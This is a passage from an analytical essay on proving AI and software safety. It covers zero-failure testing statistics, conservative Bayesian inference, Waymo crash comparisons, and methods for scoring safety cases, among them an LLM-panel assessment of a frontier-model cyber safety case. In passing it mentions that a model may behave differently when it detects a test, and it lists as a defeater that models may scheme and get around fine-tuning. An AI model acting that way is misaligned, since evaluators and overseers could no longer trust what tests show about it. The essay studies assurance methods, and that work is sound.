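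Suppose 10 of 100 medical assistants are practically harmless and the other 90 each cause a death in one in a million conversations. Each assistant is tested in 3 million conversations. All 10 harmless ones finish without causing a death, as do an average of about 4.5 of the other 90, by luck. An assistant with a clean record then has only a 69% chance of being one of the harmless ones. If 90 of the 100 had been harmless to begin with, the chance would be over 99% with the same test and the same "95% confidence".

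A regulator who reads the 95% as the company's credence could therefore be too trusting or too suspicious. To get a credence from a test, someone has to say how probable each possible rate of harm was before the test.

### Predicting the next year of use

Bayesian statistics starts from such a prior distribution and updates it on the test results. The traditional choice for someone who claims to know nothing is the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance that the next m uses are harmless, given that the last n were, is then

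∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After a million harmless conversations, the chance that the next 100 million are all harmless is about 1%. After 100 million it is one half, and it reaches 95% only after 1.9 billion, or 19 years without a death.

Under the same prior, harm-free testing supports a claim about the rate of harm much more strongly than a claim that no harm will occur. Zhao and colleagues found that the testing needed for a rate claim under the uniform prior differs from the classical requirement by a single trial. So after 3 million harmless conversations, the company would be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, but only about 3% confident that nobody will die in the coming year.

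The company could fairly object that nobody believes the uniform prior. It gives the assistant a 50% chance of killing more than half of the people who talk to it, and a one-in-a-million chance of killing fewer than one in a million. A more reasonable prior would give more hopeful predictions, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the conclusion depends heavily on the prior when a test produces few or no failures. People often choose a prior because it looks plausible or makes the algebra easy, which adds assumptions they have no evidence for.

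### Rates too low to test

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades before AI companies did. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that, without strong prior knowledge, a program that has run for some period without a failure has only about an even chance of running for the same period again without one. The uniform-prior formula gives this result when m equals n. Some systems must be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could show they meet the requirement.

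Ricky Butler and George Finelli came to the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and examined two ways around it. One was to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, but this still required too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the other versions could outvote a faulty one. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10 billion uses. Testing can't confirm that the failures are independent, because that would mean measuring how often the versions fail together, a rate too low to measure by testing.

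If a company had a second language model check the medical assistant's answers, both models could easily make the same mistake about a drug if they had learned from similar text. The same multiplication could therefore underestimate how often both are wrong.

The best-known calculation for AI is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, it would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10^−8), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the car is 20% better than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles by the classical method. Zhao and colleagues calculate that about 43 people would die during those miles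 if the car's true death rate were exactly 20% below that of human drivers.

### Confidence that software is fault-free

Aircraft software has to be safer than any of these tests could show, yet regulators approve it. Rushby explains how this can be reasonable with a formula that he takes from Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo (2013):

P(no failure in n uses) = p_nf + (1 − p_nf) × (1 − p_F|f)^n.

Here p_nf is the assessor's credence that the software is fault-free, meaning it has no defect that could cause the failure in question. p_F|f is the chance that software with such a defect fails in any one use. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but p_nf does not change, because fault-free software will never fail in that way.

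Applied to the medical assistant, the formula makes a modest credence in fault-freeness more valuable in the long run than an extremely low rate:

| | Chance of no death in 1 year | In 10 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate known to be 1 in 10 billion | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 90% chance of being fault-free, otherwise a rate of 1 in 10 million | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Testing alone could hardly match this. Under the uniform prior, a 90% chance of a harmless century requires nine harmless centuries first.

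Because the software may have faults after all, Rushby combines the 90% confidence that it has none with a record of failure-free use. Strigini and Povyakalo found the prior for p_F|f that gives the worst prediction, so an assessor can use their result without knowing the true prior. If p_nf is above 0.9 and the software has completed a tenth of its intended uses without failing, the chance that it will complete the rest without failing is well above the floor of p_nf. For example, if 10 million of the year's 100 million conversations have been harmless, the chance that the other 90 million will be too is at least about 93%.

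Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve this kind of worst-case problem more generally. By their formula, an assessor who was 90% confident that the system had no faults, and has since seen a million harmless conversations, can put the probability that the next 100 million will also be harmless at 90% or more. The uniform prior gave 1% on the same record. Nearly all of the difference comes from what the assessor believed before the first conversation, so that belief needs a very good justification.

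Rushby interprets a p_nf of 0.9 as the expectation that if ten systems passed the same assessment, at most one would ever have a critical failure, though he acknowledges that such numbers rest on very subjective grounds. He looks to history for evidence about aircraft, and as of 2020 he knew of no catastrophic failure of a civil aircraft that anyone had attributed to software developed to the strictest level of the industry's standard. He does not count the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes because, as far as anyone knew, the software met its requirements and the requirements were wrong.

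### What could be fault-free in a language model

This formula cannot support the claim that the medical assistant never gives a wrong answer. Every widely used language model has given wrong answers, so p_nf is 0, which leaves only the shrinking second term.

The claim that the assistant never gives *fatal* advice looks more promising, because fault-freeness concerns one kind of failure and the assistant may never have caused a death, but an assessor would still need some reason to think that it cannot. No one has specified which sentences would be fatal to which users, so engineers can't check the assistant against a specification as they can a conventional program. Language models pick their words partly at random and usually give every possible word some probability, so a fatal sentence is at best extremely improbable. There is also no record of language models passing an assessment and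 then proving free of a fault for decades, as there is for aircraft software.

The formula becomes usable when a much simpler system can prevent the harm when the model fails. Zhao and colleagues suggest this for driverless cars, which often have a separate safety system that can stop the car. Such a system has a simple job and may not need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The medical assistant could have a short program that checks each prescription against a table of maximum doses and blocks any that exceed the limit. An assessor could be 90% confident that this program is fault-free, even knowing that the model often gets doses wrong.

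If a second neural network did the checking, it would also have a known error rate, and the original problem would return. The 90% applies only to prescriptions above the limit in the table. A patient with failing kidneys can die from a dose that the table permits, just as the 737 MAX software could satisfy its requirements and still bring down an aircraft. A user can also die because the assistant told them their chest pain was indigestion, in a conversation that the program does not check.

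### Conservative Bayesian inference

Often an assessor can justify only a prior belief that is weaker than a belief that the system has no faults and less detailed than a complete probability distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor state only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this target". Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion after the test.

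Zhao and colleagues apply it to the claim that a driverless car is at least as safe as human drivers, with a death rate below p = 1.09 × 10^−8 per mile. The engineers aimed for a rate a hundred times lower, ε = 1.09 × 10^−10, and before road testing the assessors are 90% confident that the car meets that target.

1. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the target. It puts the other 10% just above p, where the car fails the claim but is hardest to catch.
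2. The odds that the car is good are therefore 9 to 1 at the start. A credence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence has to improve the odds by a factor of 19/9 ≈ 2.1.
3. In n miles without a death, the odds improve by a factor of e^(n(p − ε)). Setting this equal to 2.1 gives n = ln 2.1 / (p − ε), or about 69 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock's classical method required 275 million miles. But a calculation that starts from only 10% confidence among the assessors that the engineers met the target gives 476 million miles.

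The reduction in miles is less impressive than it looks, because the assessors start with a credence of 90% and the 69 million miles only raise it to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest taking the starting figure from the share of similar systems that passed similar checks and then proved safe over long use, and lowering it somewhat out of caution. This might work for a simple braking system, but I don't see where a figure of 90% would come from for a new kind of language model.

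Prior confidence also helps little with extremely low rates, since n still grows in proportion to 1/p. If the medical company were 90% sure of having achieved a rate of 1 in 100 million, it could support a rate below one in a million with about 755,000 harmless conversations instead of 3 million. But to support a rate below 1 in 10 billion, it would need about 7.5 billion conversations, or 75 years of use, even if it started 90% sure of a rate a hundred times lower. It could also never support a rate below the one it was already confident of having achieved, however long it tested, because it started with no justified belief about lower rates.

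After a failure, the method becomes very demanding. In the example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues find that it requires 79 billion miles to support a rate 20% below that of human drivers, compared with about 5 billion under the classical method. The least favourable prior now places the good possibility at the lowest rate any car could have, one death in 10^15 miles, at which 43 deaths would be almost impossible. A car with 43 deaths in 79 billion miles would have an observed rate about one-sixteenth of the rate to be demonstrated, so the requirement is arguably too cautious.

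A calculation that is conservative for one claim can be too optimistic for another. The worst prior for "the rate is below one in a million" differs from the worst prior for "the next year will be harmless", and Zhao and colleagues show that any error from using one in place of the other makes the result too optimistic. A company that wants to make both claims therefore needs a separate calculation for each.

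### Tests that do not resemble use

These results all depend on the test conversations being a fair sample of the real ones. If 1% of the public's conversations were of a kind the testers never considered, such as someone asking on behalf of a relative who has lost consciousness, and one in 1,000 of those were fatal, about 1,000 people would die each year. The assistant could still pass a test of any length, because the test would include none of those conversations. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

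Records from real use are better in this respect, but only if somebody notices the harm. When a user dies at home, the family may not know that the user had talked to the AI. If reviewers recognise only half of the fatal answers, the bound doubles to about 6/n.

Successful interventions are hard to record too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that makes a driverless car brake when it expects danger. If the car brakes and no harm follows, this doesn't show the braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The same problem arises if the assistant sends someone to hospital and they turn out to be fine.

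Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with records that omit the type of failure. In their illustration, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, twice by braking needlessly and twice by failing to brake. If the log recorded only "four errors", an assessor could not tell whether the monitor missed danger four times or never. By the classical method, four misses would support a claim that the rate of missed danger is below about 1 in 5,500, while no misses would support a claim that it is below about 1 in 17,000. Salako and Muhammad find that even a deliberately cautious use of such coarse records can produce dangerously optimistic claims. A hospital would have the same problem if it logged the assistant's "errors" without separating needless referrals from missed heart attacks.

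### Trials that are not independent

The zero-failure bound also depends on each conversation being an independent trial. If conversations came in batches of 1,000 that were either all harmless or all fatal, a million harmless conversations would count as only 1,000 trials, and the bound would be 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give reasons to expect failures to cluster. A first failure can corrupt a program's internal state and make further failures more likely. Conditions can also stay difficult for a while, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. Salako and Zhao extend conservative Bayesian inference to a model in which the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous use failed. Their method lets assessors state how much they doubt that the uses are independent.

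One of their results is that harm-free testing can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. An assessor might consider only two possibilities. The assistant may cause independent deaths at a rate of 1 in 10 million, which the assessor thinks is 99% likely. Or it may be harmless most of the time but cause 400 deaths at once about every two years, for instance after a faulty update. This would be an average rate of 2 in a million. Then a year passes without a death. The chance of this was about 0.005% under the first possibility and about 61% under the second, so the assessor's credence that the rate is below 1 in a million falls from 99% to under 1%.

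A sensible assessor would also have considered a third possibility, that deaths are independent and much rarer than 1 in 10 million, and a year without deaths would have made that more likely. But someone who reports only what they can justify may have no grounds for giving it any probability. Salako and Zhao conclude that operational testing is futile unless assessors have enough confidence before it begins. They also find that seeing a few failures sometimes gives more confidence than seeing none. This seems reasonable, since isolated failures are evidence that failures do not come in clusters.

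Salako and Muhammad (2025) report that the usual assumption of independence still gives a conservative answer in some of their scenarios, but that in others even a small departure from independence has a large effect.

### Systems that change

A company that needs 300 years of conversations with one version of its assistant will never get them. If it replaces the model every month, each version has about 8 million conversations. If none of them causes harm, the company can claim at best that the rate for that version is below about 1 in 2.8 million. To claim a lower rate, it has to argue that evidence about old versions applies to the new one. That argument is harder to make after a death. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a redesign after a fatal accident may make the earlier data obsolete.

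Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculate the effect of a little doubt about an update. In their example, a driverless car has completed the 69 million harm-free miles it needed, and the company then releases a new version or moves the same car to a new city.

| Confidence that the new version or city is no worse | Further harmless miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

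With 80% confidence, the company needs more miles than it did for the original car, because the original calculation started from 90% confidence that the engineers had met a very demanding target. For the new version, the assessors believe only that it is probably no worse than the old one. A very long record for the old version can even increase the miles needed for the new one, because it fits well with the possibility that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one is not.

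Researchers have since looked for ways to reuse old evidence. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper describes several extensions of the method. One combines a system's record before a change with prior confidence that the system is fault-free, and it helps most when there is little data from after the change. The paper also describes confidence bootstrapping, proposed by Bishop and colleagues, in which a company starts with a small deployment and uses each harmless period to justify a prediction about a somewhat longer one.

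Extending an AI system's use in small steps limits the damage if the system turns out to be bad, but it does not make a long harmless future more likely. Under the uniform prior, an assistant that has had a million harmless conversations has a 95% chance of completing about 53,000 more without harm. If the company extends use by about 5% at a time, each step has the same 95% chance of being harmless if the earlier ones were, and the assistant reaches 100 million conversations after about 90 steps. The chance that all 90 steps are harmless is 0.95^90, or about 1%, the same as if the company had extended use to 100 million conversations in one step.

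### Which harms Waymo's mileage can bound

Waymo's driverless taxis have now covered enough miles for some of this to be applied to them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. It compares the taxis' crash rates with those of human drivers on the same types of road in the same places, using mileage figures from Waymo and crash reports the company had to file with the federal government.

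Rarer harms took more miles to measure. An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than for human drivers. With 56.7 million miles, the later study could also show significant reductions in crashes that set off an airbag and in those with a suspected serious injury or worse. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were down by 96% (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. The cars were not significantly worse than people in any of the eleven crash types, though for the rarest types this may only mean there was too little data.

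The study did not test deaths as a separate outcome. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, and more than half the time they would cause none. Even a record without deaths could therefore support only the claim that the death rate is below about five times the human rate. Serious injuries are much more common. Waymo's published human benchmark is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, or about 12 over the same distance, so a much lower count is informative.

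Quartz (2026) reports a more recent total of over 220 million miles up to March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than for human drivers on the same routes. That total is still short of the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, though the fleet would have reached it about five months later at its average pace since January 2025. It is well above the 69 million miles that were enough in the conservative Bayesian example, so an assessor's verdict on deaths could depend on how confident they were in the cars beforehand. Under both calculations, the miles would have to be free of deaths and the cars similar enough over the years to count as one system.

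A total can also hide large differences between cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, did its own comparison over about 50 million miles. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would report to the police, but the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. For Atlanta, Waymo (2026) gives 5.4 million miles, in which a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Such a driver would have none about 30% of the time, so a clean record there is only weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of these crashes. Waymo's reductions in airbag and injury crashes in the city are statistically significant, however.

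IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies report their crashes but not their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* includes those companies by comparing the kinds of crashes they have, and acknowledges that this comparison doesn't show how often they crash. Similarly, if the developer of a medical assistant published the number of complaints but not the number of conversations, regulators couldn't calculate a complaint rate.

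Mileage is least informative about a fault that would affect the whole fleet at once, such as an update that makes every car misjudge the same kind of junction. For that harm, a hundred cars driving a mile each on the same software are closer to one trial than to a hundred. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. If no such fault had occurred in the six years since, and each year counted as one trial, the record would support only the claim that the chance of one is below about 40% a year. The problem is more extreme for a medical assistant, because a single model may handle all 100 million conversations.

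## Doubt about the argument and attempts to measure it

An upper limit on the probability of harm, calculated from tests in which no harm occurred, may be far too low if the tests did not resemble real use or the graders missed dangerous answers. The calculation would not show either problem, so an assessor must also consider how likely the company's argument is to be wrong and how bad things would be if it were.

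### Adding the risk that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, study this problem in calculations about very unlikely catastrophes. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster, they point out, really gives its probability on the assumption that the argument is watertight. The total probability has two parts:

P(harm) = P(sound) × P(harm if sound) + P(flawed) × P(harm if flawed).

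Suppose a calculation puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind it is flawed, and if it is, the disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening. The total is then

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Refining the calculation would be a waste of time here. Even if the calculated risk fell to 1 in a trillion, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000, whereas a review that halved the chance of a flaw would halve the total.

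The flaw could be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues distinguish the possibility of such a flaw from uncertainty about which model to use or what values to give its parameters. An analyst can allow for an uncertain parameter by running the model with several values, but a wrong formula would affect every run.

Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Some people feared that its collisions could create a black hole or something else that would destroy the Earth, and physicists published arguments that this would not happen. Ord and colleagues conclude that the risk is larger than the official estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. Nobody can be that sure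 of an argument. Even if only one in a million arguments of this quality were flawed, and a flaw left a one in a million chance of disaster, the total risk would be 10^−12, or 10^28 times Mangano's figure.

A risk of one in a trillion may well be acceptable, and a flaw in the physicists' argument would not alone have made the collider dangerous. The chance of harm if the argument is flawed is usually the hardest part to estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby, who use the same formula for engineered systems, describe this chance as the risk without the argument. The company might estimate it for the medical assistant from the death rate of earlier, less carefully examined assistants, but there may be no such record for the first machine of its kind.

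### The worst case

An assessor who cannot estimate that risk can assume the worst. Let y be the failure rate that the developer claims, and x the assessor's doubt that the true rate is that low. In the worst case, the rate is exactly y if the claim is true, and the system fails on every single use if the claim is false. The chance of failure on the next use is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

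With 5% doubt and a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000, this is 0.05 + 0.0001 − 0.000005, or about 5%.

Claiming a lower failure rate hardly helps if the doubt stays the same. With 5% doubt, the worst-case probability of failure is about 5% whether the claim is a rate of 1 in a billion or that the system will never fail. To bring that probability down to 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need, for instance, 99.995% confidence in a rate of 1 in 20,000.

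For most systems, this worst case is far too pessimistic. Testing would quickly expose a medical assistant that gave fatal advice in every conversation. If a system has completed 1,000 independent, typical uses without a failure, the chance of failure on the next use is only about 1.2 in 10,000, even if the 5% doubt concerns whichever failure rate then makes the outlook worst (about 1 in 900). But a record of use cannot help in this way if the harm could happen only once, or if the doubt is about the record itself, for example because the graders may not recognise a fatal answer.

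### Checking the argument before scoring it

Both formulas require a figure for the doubt about the argument. Assurance 2.0 is among the most developed attempts to calculate this figure from the structure of a safety case. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) insist that assessors check that the argument is sound before scoring it.

Each step supports a claim with one or more subclaims and usually a side-claim that states when the subclaims are enough. If the company argues that its assistant is safe because it has dealt with overdoses, drug interactions and missed emergencies, the side-claim is that there are no other serious hazards. Together, the subclaims and side-claim must guarantee the claim they support. An assessor who doubts a step attaches the doubt to it as a defeater. Every claim that depends on that step, up to the top-level claim, then counts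 as unsupported until someone refutes the defeater, repairs the case or accepts the remaining doubt as negligible.

Assessors also separate what a piece of evidence measures from what it is supposed to show. To decide where to add armour during the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted the bullet holes in planes that had returned from combat. It found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines. All these planes had survived, so the count showed where a plane could be hit and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were fewer holes. The count may have been accurate, but a high confidence score for it would not have shown where to put the armour.

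### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

Once an argument passes these checks, assessors estimate how probable each of the lowest claims is given its evidence, and combine the figures step by step until they reach the top. Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered two rules for this. With five subclaims at 95% each, the results are:

- **Product:** 0.95^5 ≈ 77%. This is correct if the subclaims are independent and the conclusion needs all of them.
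- **Sum of doubts:** 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75%. This is the Fréchet lower bound, which holds whether or not the subclaims are independent.

Barrett and colleagues write that both rules assume independence, but only the product does.

Under both rules, the final score depends only on the figures at the bottom of the argument, and it falls with every additional claim that is less than certain. Doubt accumulates in the same way in the preface paradox. The rules also give developers an incentive to leave out claims, because deleting one of the five subclaims raises the product from 77% to 81%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that unless the deleted subclaim was redundant, the remaining ones would no longer guarantee the conclusion, and the case would fail the soundness check. But a developer who argues in many small, careful steps can still score lower than one who argues in a few large ones. Bloomfield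 and Rushby therefore advised using the scores only to compare arguments or parts of an argument, and in August 2025 they stopped recommending the two rules for general use.

### Scoring by the concerns each subclaim removes

Bloomfield and Rushby published their replacement in December 2025 and reissued it in March 2026. It starts from the reasons a claim might be false, which they call concerns, and the score depends on which subclaims eliminate which concerns.

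The paper's main example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging instructions that a fault might activate. Testing gives 95% confidence in this claim, and static analysis (checking the code without running it) gives 90%. If the two methods miss problems independently, both miss a problem with probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. The second line of evidence raises confidence, whereas the old product rule would have lowered it to 85.5%.

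The side-claim here is that the two methods are different enough. If assessors are 90% confident of that, the scoring method multiplies 99.5% by 90%, giving about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from this that diversity adds little when the side-claim is doubtful. But the score is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which cannot be right, since the tests are as good as before. The multiplication treats the main claim as false whenever the side-claim is false. If assessors instead fall back on the testing in those cases, they get 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

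The choice of rule can matter more than the scores that go into it. Bloomfield and Rushby apply several rules to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the subclaims relate | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown | at least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before, which makes the later two 89% and 95% probable | 76% |
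| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | 85% |
| The strongest covers everything that the others do | 90% |
| Each addresses all the concerns, independently of the others | 99.7% |

An assessor who picks the wrong row can therefore turn a doubtful claim into a nearly certain one.

The rule for separate shares is especially easy to misuse. In another of their examples, one hazard accounts for 60% of the concerns, a second for 30% and everything else for 10%. Confidence in how the system handles them is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, so the weighted average is 90.5%. That average is correct if only one of the three situations will arise and nobody knows which. A medical assistant with 100 million conversations a year will meet all three. If the figures are the company's confidence that no one will die from wrong doses, from missed emergencies or from anything else, then "nobody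 will die" requires all three claims to be true. The probability of that is 68% if the claims are independent, and at most 80% whatever the weights are.

Where subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of the dependencies from which software calculates the probabilities. In their example, which uses invented figures, a program that passes its tests is 99.5% likely to be correct, even though an incorrect program would pass 33% of the time. Confidence is high mainly because the program was already 98.5% likely to be correct before testing. If developers also require good evidence that the specification is testable, an incorrect program passes only 13% of the time, yet the final confidence rises only to about 99.9%. The final confidence therefore barely shows how much better the tests have become at catching incorrect programs.

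### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In a 2016 report, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods for scoring safety arguments. Most used Bayesian networks or evidence theory, which Lohn recommends for expert forecasts. Graydon and Holloway altered the inventors' examples and found that every method could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe and respond to several of these cases.

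In one example, the argument is that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated two hazards, with a side-claim that there are no others. When confidence in the side-claim dropped from 99.9% to 0.01%, the confidence in safety calculated by one method fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, which multiplies by confidence in the side-claim, it would fall from 89.9% to 0.009%. They add that assessors would never reach this calculation, because an argument with such a weak side-claim would already have failed the soundness check.

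They give the same answer to a case in which 19 strong subclaims hide one very weak one. This works when the weak subclaim is obviously inadequate. But if 19 subclaims have 99% confidence and the last has 70%, which the assessors consider just enough to accept, the average is still over 97%, and a reader who sees only the average will miss the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby want people to look at the individual scores as well, and a regulator would need to insist on receiving them.

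In another counterexample, a developer raises the average confidence by splitting a subclaim. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the developer splits the stronger one into ten, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole campaign. That is true, but their defence relies on assessors to lower their estimates when a developer splits a claim, and the developer benefits if they forget.

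A method that avoids these counterexamples may still give inaccurate scores. To test its accuracy, someone would have to collect many claims that it scored at, say, 95% and check whether about 95% of them turned out to be true. Graydon and Holloway found that the inventors of scoring methods usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or on historical cases. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

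### A trial on a frontier AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried the older Assurance 2.0 rules on a template in which a developer claims that its model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The template is an inability argument, meant to show that a system cannot cause a given harm. In other arguments, the developer accepts that the system could cause the harm but claims that safeguards prevent it or that the system can be trusted.

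A developer cannot test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the argument relies on monitoring after release. In the fragment that Barrett and colleagues wrote out, the developer takes the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. Three subclaims support this:

1. Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
2. The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
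3. The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.

A side-claim is that these steps follow one another without delay. Another branch of the argument is that no past novel attack caused losses of over $1 billion in the seven days after it was detected, so an attack that uses AI will not either. Barrett and colleagues stress that the details are hypothetical and that the argument is not strong. Even if every part were true, the argument would allow losses of up to $1 billion, which is hard to describe as "no risk".

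Barrett and colleagues wanted a repeatable way to estimate probabilities for the argument in a safety case. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts gives estimates over several rounds and sees a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel answered for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

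The first test of the panel used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. It also gave less extreme probabilities than the humans did. Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, because a forecaster who gives every question the same average probability can be perfectly calibrated.

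The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters of the cyber safety case held. It put seven between 62% and 73%, including that serious attacks may stay undisclosed (69%) and that developers have incentives not to shut a model down (67%). It put the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, at 19%. If the eight were independent, the chance that none of them held would be about 1 in 3,700, although Barrett and colleagues expect developers could deal with most of them through further work.

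Over ten runs, the estimates for each defeater had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points. The method is therefore repeatable, but 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Human experts can also share mistakes, though they have different training and experience.

Barrett and colleagues assumed the probabilities for the claims in the argument for illustration, rather than getting them from the panel. The assumed probabilities, given the evidence for each claim, were 60% for detection, 90% for the update and 80% for the shutdown. With the side-claims included, the product rule gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim, and the sum of doubts gave 0%.

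They also calculated what the developer would need for 95% confidence. The fragment has seven components, namely three probabilities based on evidence and four side-claims. If all seven are equally probable, each must have a probability of at least

0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993.

An argument with 100 such components would need 99.95% for each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify even 99.3% for a claim such as the third, which predicts what a company's executives will do when a shutdown would cost them money.

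Bloomfield and Rushby reanalysed the three subclaims with their new method, but the result was still about 22% before the final side-claim. Each step matters only if the one before it succeeded, so the correct rule is to multiply the conditional probabilities, and the assumed figures were already conditional. The score is low because the argument depends on three uncertain things all going right. A developer could do better by adding a second, independent way of limiting the damage or by putting a probability into the claim itself, both of which Barrett and colleagues suggest.

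Assurance 2.0 lets a developer accept a remaining doubt, such as whether monitoring will catch an attack in time, after assessing the likelihood and severity of the harm. But the developer relies on monitoring because the attacks are unknown, so it has little basis for estimating either. This problem has no obvious solution, but Barrett and colleagues suggest placing more weight on resilience, so that the damage is tolerable even if an attack gets through.

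They conclude that it is still unclear whether any practical method can provide the very high confidence that the most serious harms require. They still recommend the exercise because the search for doubts improves the safety case and because estimates can help a developer decide which doubts to investigate first. They also want people outside the company to do some of the search, since developers who write a safety case are trying to show that their own system is safe. In one case they cite, outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident.

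### Reporting the strength of knowledge

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose doing without confidence scores. They argue that a number does not show how someone arrived at it, and that people forget how weak the original knowledge was once they have used the number in a calculation. In their method, assessors call a claim true or false only if they have strong knowledge of it, and otherwise call it uncertain.

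Knowledge counts as strong if it passes four tests:

- **Direction:** There is enough representative evidence, it consistently points one way, and the assessors have looked for evidence against the claim.
- **Interpretation:** The meaning of the evidence is uncontroversial.
- **Source:** It comes from people without a conflict of interest, or such people have verified it.
- **Method:** Whoever gathered it used a recognised method correctly, or independent experts have approved a new one.

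Assessors may also assume a claim is true if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. For example, the medical company could assume that only adults use the assistant if it checks every user's age.

The results then pass up through the argument. A claim that needs several subclaims is true only if all of them are true. If the justification for a step is false or uncertain, the claim above it is uncertain, however good the subclaims are.

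Hafver and colleagues illustrate this with a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The claim is that the tool finds cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. In their example, there is strong evidence that the tool matches experts who look at the same photographs, but nobody knows whether experts find more cracks in person. The claim is therefore uncertain, and the developers know which comparison to make next.

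The authors considered turning their rule into a probability formula. If A is the probability that the subclaims support the claim and B the probability that the step is justified, confidence would be

A × B + 0.5 × (1 − B),

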